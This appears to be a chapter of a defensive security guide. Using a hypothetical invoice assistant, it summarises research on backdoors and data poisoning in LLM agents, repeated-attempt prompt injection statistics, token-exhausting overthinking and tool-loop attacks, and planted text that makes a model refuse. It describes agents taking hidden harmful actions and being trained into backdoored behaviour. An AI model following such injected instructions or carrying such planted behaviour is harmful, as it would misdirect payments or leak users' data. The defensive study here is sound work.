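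Agents often learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent doing a task. To save money, developers let a strong "teacher" agent produce the traces and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed how a prompt injection can plant behaviour in the student without the attacker touching the training set. The teacher reads a web page or tool result that contains an injection and a trigger, and follows the injected instructions. The trace goes into the training set, and the student learns to take the same action when it meets the trigger.

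In the online shop tests, 200 of 4,000 traces were poisoned, and in the web-browsing tests, 1,242 of 54,000. The researchers also tested supplying poisoned traces directly and publishing a model that already had a backdoor. All three attacks worked, and a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential data with over 80 per cent success. Four guardrail models, which screen for harmful content, and one method of inspecting the model's weights failed to stop the attack.

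This is a planted action, and it requires little access. The attacker has to control something that the teacher reads and something that the student reads later. At the invoice firm, both could be emails. If the assistant accepts a false account today and the firm trains on the record of that task, the assistant may be more likely to comply with a similar email next year.

A firm that downloads a model also depends on whoever trained it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned, with 2,500 examples for each trigger, to send out the user's information disguised as a search query while still giving a helpful answer. When a student model learns from a backdoored teacher, reading the training data may not reveal the problem. In the method that *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines, the student writes its own answers and the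 teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, which can pass on the planted behaviour. The data contains some prompts with the trigger but doesn't need any examples of the planted answer.

### Votes as training data

Users who rate a model's answers can approve or reject them but can't write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got round this limit by asking a model to choose at random between an accurate answer and a planted one, and rewarding the planted one. They then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 of these poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

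In a multiple-choice test, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. Diluting the votes with clean examples didn't help much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73 per cent.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the animal and the financial news, its answers reverted to what it had learned before. Even a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced planted content in only 16 per cent of answers. The exception was insecure code, where the original 200 examples were enough to put the planted flaw in 60 per cent of the model's programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they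 are right, the invoice firm has reason to worry, because its assistant can already update an account. But they tested only what the model wrote, so their results don't show whether votes on its text would change its tool calls.

The training method may also matter. Most of these results come from a method that learns from separate votes for and against answers. With another common method, which compares pairs of answers, the multiple-choice shift was about 11 per cent and planted content appeared in 5 per cent of free answers. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, which seems to understate the difference.

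The abstract refers to "a single unprivileged user", but in the main experiments that user supplied a tenth of all the feedback. On a large public service, the attacker would need the provider to use the votes without limiting or reviewing them, and would then have to wait for the next round of training. The researchers didn't test any provider's safeguards. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.01 per cent of preference data measurably shifted a model's behaviour, though the shift may be too small to produce the action an attacker wants.

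### What later training removes

Training on clean data after the attack sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes leaves it almost untouched. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. In a smaller open model, corrective training cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. However, the corrective examples showed German questions with English answers, so the researchers already knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a firm would rarely know this.

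Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another and then gave them ordinary instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues saw the reverse, with the planted command surviving better in larger models. In the largest, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of later training and 92.7 per cent after the last. The trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary training has many chances to change a general preference but may never include the situation that sets off a backdoor.

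Rewarding an agent for completing its tasks doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), such training in the *Malice in Agentland* experiments improved the agents' ordinary work but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a defence for people who don't know a backdoor's trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the original too. In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new action. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original worked in fewer than 5 per cent of triggered tests in 35 of 40 runs. These results are encouraging, but they all come from one small model,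 and it is simpler for a firm to go back to a clean version if it can.

### Checks for a firm that trains on its own mail or ratings

The firm may not need to train on its mail. Account numbers belong in the approved supplier record, not in the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes more sense for things like tone or sorting invoices by type, and the firm can leave out any email that mentions bank details.

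If the firm does train a model, it should first list everyone whose text or votes could end up in the data. Each example should carry the same provenance record as a stored note, plus what the assistant did in response. These records help the firm find and remove a bad batch, but they can't show that an example is safe, because a malicious email from a supplier's hacked account would still have an accurate record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the same point about signatures, hashes and other records of origin, which improve transparency but don't establish how a model will behave.

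The next thing to work out is how much one outsider could contribute. Suppose the firm has 4,900 emails from ordinary correspondents, and an attacker sends four a day for 25 working days:

share = 100 / (4,900 + 100) = 2 per cent

If the firm waits until it has 49,900 ordinary emails, the attacker's share falls to 0.2 per cent. But the set still contains 100 poisoned emails, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that dilution gives little protection. A cap of 1 per cent per sender has the same weakness, because it would admit 50 of the attacker's emails to the smaller set and all 100 to the larger one. A fixed cap of five emails per sender is better, but an attacker with 20 addresses could still get 100 emails in, so the firm should also set one limit for all new senders combined.

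An attacker's email does the most damage if the training example also shows the assistant following its instructions. If the assistant had complied with one in five, the 100 emails would yield 20 such examples. The firm can remove them by training only on tasks whose outcome somebody has checked, for instance by confirming with a known contact at the supplier that a payment arrived.

Ratings need similar limits. Only signed-in staff should be able to vote, and there should be a cap on how many of each person's votes count. A second person should read any highly rated answer about payments before it enters the training set. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching how fast ratings arrive, how much authority the raters have and whether the pattern suddenly changes. Its example of a warning sign is a 400 per cent jump in five-star ratings for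 one tool from a single region. The caps matter more than this monitoring because a patient attacker who votes twice a week would not cause such a jump.

Before a new version goes live, the firm should test it for the action the firm fears, using cases kept out of training. For the invoice assistant, the cases would be requests to pay a changed account, run on the copy of the payment tool used in the memory tests. The tester should vary anything that could serve as a trigger, including the supplier's name and the email's language and formality, and repeat each case several times. As in the memory tests, the tester should judge the result by the account the assistant tries to pay. Running the same cases on the previous version shows whether training made the difference. A clean result can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try, so the limits on the payment tool have to stay in place.

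The firm should keep each version of the model together with its training data and settings. If a provider hosts the model, the firm should ask in advance how long older versions remain available. If a version fails the test, the firm can return to the last one trained before the suspect examples arrived, remove those examples and train again from there. If the older version fails in the same way, the new examples are probably not the cause.

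## Measuring resistance to repeated attempts, and the comparison with brute force

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. The invoice firm therefore learns very little about its assistant from one test email, and little more from a published success rate unless the developer also gives the number of tries. People often call this persistence brute force, a term from password guessing. The comparison helps readers see why a low success rate is not reassuring, but it also brings to mind defences that work less well against injection than against guessing.

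### Guessing a password and guessing a wording

In a brute-force attack, the attacker tries possible passwords until one opens the account. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. If all are equally likely and the attacker never repeats a guess, the chance of success after k guesses is k/10,000. A wrong guess rules out only that PIN. A bank that blocks the card after three wrong guesses limits a thief's chance to 0.03 per cent, so a short code is good enough for a cash machine.

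Injection rewards persistence for the same reason. An email costs almost nothing to send, a failed one rarely brings any penalty, and a program can write new versions all night. But the two attacks differ in ways that mostly favour the injector:

| | Guessing a password | Injecting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What works | One exact string | Any of many wordings, or possibly none |
| What a failure reveals | That this guess was wrong | Often how far the attack got |
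| Repeating a failed try | Useless | May work, because a model's output varies |
| Where the attacker can practise | On the account, or on stolen password data | On any copy of the same product or model |
| Targets reached by one try | Usually one account | Every agent that reads the planted text |

Much of the evidence for these differences comes from a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success if the agent took a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of that action. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text came in and knew exactly which action they had to cause,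 which is more than real attackers usually know.

The competition shows that prompt injection is very different from searching for one key. A group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. But many texts that had succeeded once failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. A correct password works every time until somebody changes it, while an injection has only some probability of working on each attempt.

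An attacker can use the response to a near miss to choose the next attempt. Participants in the competition could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Radware's researchers similarly used the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to reword their email to it. The invoice firm can reveal less by having its assistant send strangers a neutral acknowledgement. A reply such as "I can't change the account until the owner confirms it" shows the stranger which obstacle is left.

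Someone guessing passwords can practise without the target noticing only after stealing data from it, usually a file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against. Someone developing a prompt injection can practise by subscribing to the same assistant, and may even be able to use a different model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in their study. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore gives a firm little protection, since an attack developed against a resistant model may well work on the one the firm uses.

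Attackers also try one common password on thousands of accounts, which is the nearest equivalent of planting a web page. But they have to make each login attempt themselves, whereas an agent that visits a planted page makes the attempt for them.

### The formula for repeated tries

Suppose that every try has the same chance p of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

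P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, can be used to test this formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Rivals including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92 per cent. These models are now old, but the figures still show how success rates can grow with repeated attempts.

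| Tries | Simple formula | Reported | If 37% of scenarios never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The simple formula is roughly right at ten tries and far too high at a hundred. The likeliest reason is that the scenarios were not equally difficult. Some fall within the first few tries, and from then on the remaining tries go into scenarios where the attacker has little chance or none. To allow for this, p has to vary from scenario to scenario, and the average has to come last:

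P(success within k tries) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

E is the average over scenarios. If p varies between scenarios and there is more than one try, this gives a lower figure than putting the average p into the simple formula.

The last column of the table is my own illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that attacks never succeed in 37 per cent of the scenarios and that each attempt in the others has about a 7.5 per cent chance of succeeding.

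Two adjustable numbers can easily match three results, so other mixtures would fit too. The curve would also flatten if the attempts were very similar, because a second attempt would then add little to the chance of success.

A firm needs to know whether its payment task is one of the breakable scenarios, because the 63 per cent average doesn't describe either kind. In this illustration, an attacker facing a breakable scenario has a 54 per cent chance of success after ten tries and is almost certain to succeed within a hundred, while an attacker facing any other scenario never succeeds.

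The simple formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. It is calculated from the first try, but an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the twentieth.

### Results by surface and number of tries

Later results depend heavily on the surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Claude Opus 5 (July) cover coding, web browsing and graphical interfaces, which the agent operates by looking at the screen and clicking. The Claude figures below are for models that reason before acting and have no added safeguards. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

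| Model and test | Rate per try | Tries | Success within those tries | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.06% of 389 scenarios | 2.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 67% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios | 66% |
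| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios | 31% |
| Opus 5, fixed stock of attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The simple formula overestimates in every case except those where nothing succeeded. The graphical-interface result for Opus 5 shows why most clearly. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 tries, or 0.54 per cent, but all 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. In each of the other 13 scenarios, the attacker failed in all 200 tries. The average would greatly understate the risk to a firm whose payment screen resembled the one vulnerable scenario.

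Fourteen scenarios is also a very small sample. With one failure in 14, the true failure rate could be as high as about 30 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so small differences between such counts mean little. For example, when Anthropic turned on an added safeguard in the coding test of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11.

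The coding rows don't show that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.6, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves with experience and the July card has no result for Opus 4.6. In that card, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of the 40 scenarios.

The last row comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, for which Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. The success rate within 15 tries was 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. For the other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, it was 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. A single try succeeded more often against Sol (3.1 per cent) than 15 tries did against Opus 5. Opus 5's lead is large, but people had written these attacks against earlier models, so the result is better evidence of how it handles attacks developed elsewhere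 than of what a determined person could do by practising on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra. Astra's failure rate of 0.21 per cent is almost the same as the 0.2 per cent for Opus 5, but the two figures come from different tests with different attacks, so they don't show that the models are equally safe. OpenAI's figure is also an average per query, so it doesn't show whether the failures are spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that is better suited to persistent attackers, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. The card also covers an outside evaluation with Gray Swan, which a buyer should read alongside the internal figure.

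These results may not hold for a successor such as Claude Opus 5.5. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, though both models come from the same developer. A firm should ask for figures on the exact version it will run, tested in the setting where it will run it.

### How the attacker's skill changes the score

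According to Anthropic's February card, no attack on Opus 4.5 through the graphical interface succeeded in 200 tries per scenario when the model reasoned before acting. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6 per cent of the scenarios. The success rate against Opus 4.6 also rose from zero to 78.6 per cent. The models had not changed, so the earlier zeros were due to the weakness of the first attacker.

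*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in making the field's defences look weak.

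The original tests were misleading because many used a fixed list of known attacks. Developers often build or train a defence using such examples, so it can do well by recognising them. A real attacker sees the defence first and then writes something new. The results from Nasr and colleagues show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist new ones, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need, because the attackers in the study had generous computing resources.

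The evidence on whether people or programs make better testers is now mixed. In a selected comparison by Nasr and colleagues, human participants as a group broke every case, while an automated search broke 69 per cent. But OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, later succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for humans. GPT-Red worked on an internal copy of the public competition's test environment. The two comparisons involve different targets and different people, so they don't settle which is better. The second result suggests that attackers may soon need very little human labour to practise skilfully on a copy of a firm's application.

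### Who ran the tests

Developers ran or commissioned most of these tests, and they have an interest in the results. The competition had some protection against this. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and showed each person the models in a different order, so nobody could single out a company's product. Yet employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper with staff from the British and American government institutes, and Gray Swan sells security testing.

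Anthropic ran the comparison in which Opus 5 came first. It tested its own models without added safeguards and reached the others through public services that may have had some, which would have favoured its rivals. But Anthropic also chose the 1,130 attacks from a larger collection. It warns that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was one of the targets.

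OpenAI's own test ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Anthropic's, with Sol the easiest to attack instead of the hardest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. Both rankings may be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red and averaged single attacks, while the Gray Swan attacks came from a public contest and the reported comparison allowed 15 tries. If a buyer used only one ranking to choose between Terra and Sol, the choice would depend on whose attacks were used in that test.

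Some developers publish too little for such a check. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026, only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one surface, though it has published more since, and Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. VentureBeat also reports a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3 per cent to 78.5 per cent when the attacker could continue over several turns. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the figures don't transfer to injection. An injection attack can also take several turns, as an email thread with a supposed supplier easily could, but the public injection competition excluded multi-turn attacks.

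An accurate success rate can mislead if its denominator is unclear. For the Chrome extension that uses Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that 1.4 per cent of the attacks the model encountered succeeded with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 tries in each environment, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds could be much higher than 1.4 per cent.

The competition's headline figure of 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 mostly counts attacks that also stayed hidden from the user. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action, hidden or not, in roughly 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. For the invoice firm, a payment to the wrong account is a loss even if the assistant mentions it afterwards. Only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with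 no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

### Reading a zero, and reading 0.2 per cent

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. Opus 5 achieved that rate only with auto mode, an optional set of safeguards that checks both incoming text and outgoing actions. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios when Opus 5 reasoned first and 15 when it didn't. Anthropic's browser product always runs with at least some safeguards, so those figures don't describe normal use either. The test didn't include the configuration in between, with auto mode off and only the standard checks on incoming text.

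A zero also leaves room for failures that the test was too small to find. If the true share of breakable scenarios were p, the chance of seeing none in 129 would be (1 − p)^129. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3 per cent

Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives an approximate upper limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the same attacker could still succeed within ten tries in up to about one scenario in 43. The 1,290 individual tries don't justify a tighter limit, because ten tries at the same scenario are far from independent. The limit holds only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them by hand. It made sure the agent always saw the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But a person who spends a month on one target may devise better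 attacks than those in the test.

The opposite mistake is to treat a rate of 0.2 per cent as harmless. If 10,000 agents read a planted page and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of following it, the expected number of successes is

10,000 × 0.002 = 20

The attacker has published one page and does not need to try again. If the agents responded independently, the attack would almost certainly succeed at least once.

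In reality they would not be independent, since many of the agents would run the same model and read the same words. The 0.2 per cent is an average over many attacks, most of which probably never work. Suppose one page in 40 succeeds 8 per cent of the time and the other 39 never do. The average is still 0.2 per cent, but a given page compromises either about 800 agents or none. An attacker who first tests pages on a private copy will publish the page that works.

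The invoice firm has only one assistant, but a single email can still give an attacker repeated attempts. If the assistant goes through the whole inbox every morning, it reads the attacker's email again each day. If each reading has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success over 30 mornings is about 6 per cent, with no further work by the attacker. Software that automatically restarts a failed task has the same effect. The assistant should therefore process each message only once.

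### A test plan for the invoice assistant

The firm should start by writing several scenarios for each path on its map that leads to a payment or a change in a supplier's record. These might include an ordinary invoice with a changed account, a reply in an existing thread, and a page the assistant opens to check a supplier. The firm should run these tests on the same copy as the memory tests. A scenario counts as broken if the assistant tries to pay the wrong account or saves it to the supplier's record, even if it tells the owner.

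The tester should fix the number of tries before starting, for example 50 per scenario, and use all of them even after a success. Stopping at the first success would show that the attack can work, but not how often. Each try should begin with a clean session and memory. Conversations that span several emails need separate runs, with the number of messages fixed in advance.

The tester should know which defences are in place and be free to change the attack between tries after reading the assistant's replies and the log. Most criminals would know less, but a test that depends on the attacker's ignorance will be out of date as soon as someone buys the same product. If the firm can afford it, it should use both a person and an automated tool. Attacks that worked in earlier rounds are worth keeping to check that old vulnerabilities haven't returned, but they can't replace new attempts after a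 change of model or filter.

The test report should give results for each scenario, because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the tester makes 50 tries at each of 20 scenarios. No attack succeeds in 18 of them, one succeeds in another, and 20 succeed in the last. The overall success rate is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1 per cent, but the rate in the last scenario is 40 per cent, and the firm should fix that weakness before doing anything else. The report should also state in how many scenarios an attack had succeeded by the first, tenth and fiftieth try. Even if no attack had succeeded in any of the 20, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 14 per cent, on the same assumption of a random sample. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 scenarios without a failure, which is more than a small firm will manage. It can ask its supplier for results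 on that scale and spend its own effort on the few tasks that move money.

Once the assistant is in use, the firm can limit repeated attempts, as a bank does with PINs. If each try has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and tries are independent, cutting the number of tries from 200 to 5 lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63 to 2.5 per cent. But the limit doesn't cover tries made on another copy of the assistant. An attacker who has practised there until half of all tries succeed will probably succeed within five tries.

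The limit should also count blocked attempts to change a particular supplier's account, whoever sent them and through whatever source, because an attacker whose address is blocked after three failures can get a new one for free. After the third blocked attempt in a month, ordinary software could stop the assistant from handling that supplier's payments until somebody has looked into it. The stop should cover only that supplier. If it froze all payments, an attacker could easily halt the firm's work by flooding it with failed attempts.

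The firm should record each blocked attempt, including the message, the sender, the model version, the action the assistant attempted and the check that stopped it. A successful injection may hide itself, as EchoLeak did, so a run of blocked attempts recorded against one supplier may be the only warning the firm gets.

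## Testing for overload and forced refusal, and the comparison with denial of service

An attacker who can't get the invoice assistant to pay may still be able to stop it working or make it expensive to run. An attack that stops people from using a service is called denial of service. The review *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the usual methods: sending more requests than the system can handle, input that crashes it, or queries that take a lot of computing to answer. In the distributed form, the requests come from many computers at once, so the defender can't end the attack by blocking one address.

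People who compare prompt injection with denial of service may mean that injection can cause a denial of service or that the two work alike. There is good experimental evidence that injection can cause a denial of service. But the two mostly work differently, because an attacker who wants a payment needs the assistant to keep running.

OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models includes "unbounded consumption", which expanded an older entry on denial of service, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as an application letting users run the model excessively and without control. This can cause an outage, slow service, a large bill or a copied model. Running up the bill is commonly called "denial of wallet", the term used in SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’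 risks in AI models*. OWASP's definition is about what users do, but with prompt injection the user's request can be normal, and the extra work comes from text that somebody else planted.

### Text that makes a model reason at length

The user often can't see a model's written reasoning, but the provider charges for it as output. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated puzzles in material that a model would read, along with a pretext for solving them. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before correctly answering the user's real question, so the user noticed only a longer wait. The puzzles that are hardest for people did not always use the most tokens. Three models used about 21,000 tokens on an average Sudoku but only 8,900 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers think models spend longest on tasks with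 many small, checkable steps.

On o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attack raised average reasoning from 570 to 7,150 tokens on one set of factual questions and from 160 to 7,440 on another. The paper reports these as 13-fold and 46-fold increases, but the attack added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases. The second multiple is larger because those questions were easier and needed less reasoning to begin with. A firm estimating its bill should therefore use the number of tokens added rather than the multiple. On GPT-5, an attack tuned to the surrounding text raised reasoning from about 560 to 15,500 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 86 per cent.

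The researchers also put puzzles in files that coding agents read. The most effective place was a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a type of task. Reasoning rose 4.3-fold for Codex, 2.8-fold for Claude Code and 12.7-fold for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 17-fold, but the highest in its table of results is 12.7.) Claude Code's reasoning rose the least, but its other output rose from about 2,500 to 10,500 tokens, so a tester who counted only reasoning would have missed most of the extra tokens. The researchers note that the agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles.

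Under attack, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but they compare totals under attack, so part of the increase may come from newer models reasoning longer in general.

None of the three commercial or open detectors the researchers tried flagged the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. It worked better to have another model paraphrase outside text before the main model read it. This cut reasoning under the tailored attack to 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60 to 40 per cent. Paraphrasing would be a poor choice for invoices, where a single changed digit matters.

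### Loops of tool calls

A developer can cap the length of each reply, which limits how much output one planted puzzle can cause in a single reply. But an agent writes many replies during a task. If each is capped at M tokens and the agent writes n of them, the output can reach n × M tokens. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes how research on these attacks moved from single long replies to chains of tool calls.

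Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious versions of ordinary tools. Each one returned the correct result only after the agent had called it several times with long inputs, and until then it reported that the task was progressing. The researchers ran the attack on six models in a simulator that limited each reply to 16,384 tokens. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large produced 57,255 output tokens per query instead of 87, a 658-fold increase. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 81,830 tokens in one set of tests, where the attack worked and the task still succeeded in 96.2 per cent of cases, compared with a task success rate of 98.1 per cent without the attack.

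Input grows as well, because the application usually sends earlier tool results back to the model with every new call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

input = N · P + T · N(N − 1)/2

where P is the length of the starting prompt and T is what each tool result adds. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and forty calls use 860,000. Four times as many calls therefore cost about 13 times as much input.

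In their tests, a malicious tool returned padded results and encouraged the agent to continue. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so the dollar amounts are out of date. But costs grow because of how applications handle session history, which would affect newer models too.

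Deleting old tool results saves money but can stop an agent from finishing tasks that depend on them. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the results, agents finished only 2 of 12 such tasks. When ordinary software replaced the results with short summaries of the facts, agents finished 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. Keeping the results in full cost 21 to 36 per cent more than deleting or summarising them, in tests where the results contained a lot of unneeded text.

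An agent can also get stuck in a loop without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as its output included a web search request, and each search made the next prompt longer. The common frameworks for building agents offer step limits, but developers leave them out, set them too high or attach them to code outside the loop.

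Those 47 projects are only 0.7 per cent of the total, but the scan could find only loops visible in the code. Zhang and colleagues cite another study, AgentDoS, which tested 20 open-source agents as they ran, varying the inputs automatically, and found 36 resource faults in 16 of them. The two studies looked for different faults, so neither gives a rate for agents in general. The invoice firm should test its own step limit by running a task that would exceed it.

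### Planted text that makes a model refuse

An attacker can also deny service without using up any resources, by getting the model to refuse to answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) demonstrated this on systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a model. A single planted "blocker" document led the system to refuse a question the attacker had chosen. At the invoice firm, a fraudster or a vandal might use one email to stop the assistant from answering whether a particular supplier has changed its bank details, while every other question still worked normally.

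Each document in the 2024 attack blocked only one question and its paraphrases, and the paper left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. The automated method for writing these documents had to query the target system, and the documents it produced were easy to detect.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes an attack on the safety filter instead. The attacker slips text into a user's harmless request, for example by altering a saved prompt template, so that the filter rejects the request as unsafe. An outsider who can only send email doesn't have that access. But a filter that checks incoming documents can also wrongly reject a harmless one, and a stricter filter may do so more often.

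Anthropic gave developers a test string that makes Claude refuse, so they can check how their software handles a refusal. A forum thread, *blocking claude*, quotes advice to put the string in web pages and files so that Claude ends any conversation in which it reads them. One commenter points out that Anthropic could make Claude ignore the string when it arrives through a tool, so the trick may not last.

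Some pages in Google's web scan held text meant to keep AI agents away. Help Net Security labels this denial of service, but a site owner who adds such text is turning visitors away from their own page, which differs from attacking someone else's server. The invoice firm might still lose a morning's work if its assistant opened such a page while checking a new supplier and the whole session ended. The application should record that it couldn't read the page and continue with the other invoices.

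Whether the application can do that depends on how it handles refusals. In an article for the website Hacking the Cloud, Frichette recommends that software detect a refusal and clear or trim the context before trying again. If it resends the whole conversation, it also resends the text that caused the refusal. An application that retries automatically could therefore get repeated refusals, and its operator would pay for each attempt.

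### Where the comparison fails

One planted text can be enough to deny service, whereas a flood needs many requests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that denial of service in agents often comes from how much work the agent does, not from the number of requests. The standard limit on requests per sender would therefore not stop a single email. Blocking addresses doesn't help much either, because the firm's own assistant fetches the text. A planted web page can also affect every agent that visits it, while a distributed flood sends traffic from many machines to one victim.

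The service may also stay up during an attack. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, nearly every user would have received a correct result, and a monitor that checked only whether the service was answering would have reported no problem. The harm falls on whoever pays for the tokens, which could be the firm if it pays the model provider by use, or the company that sells the assistant if the firm pays a flat subscription. Other users can also suffer when they share the hardware. In the simulator, a single attack setup running 25 queries at a time filled 35 to 74 per cent of the memory that the graphics processors use to keep track of text in progress.

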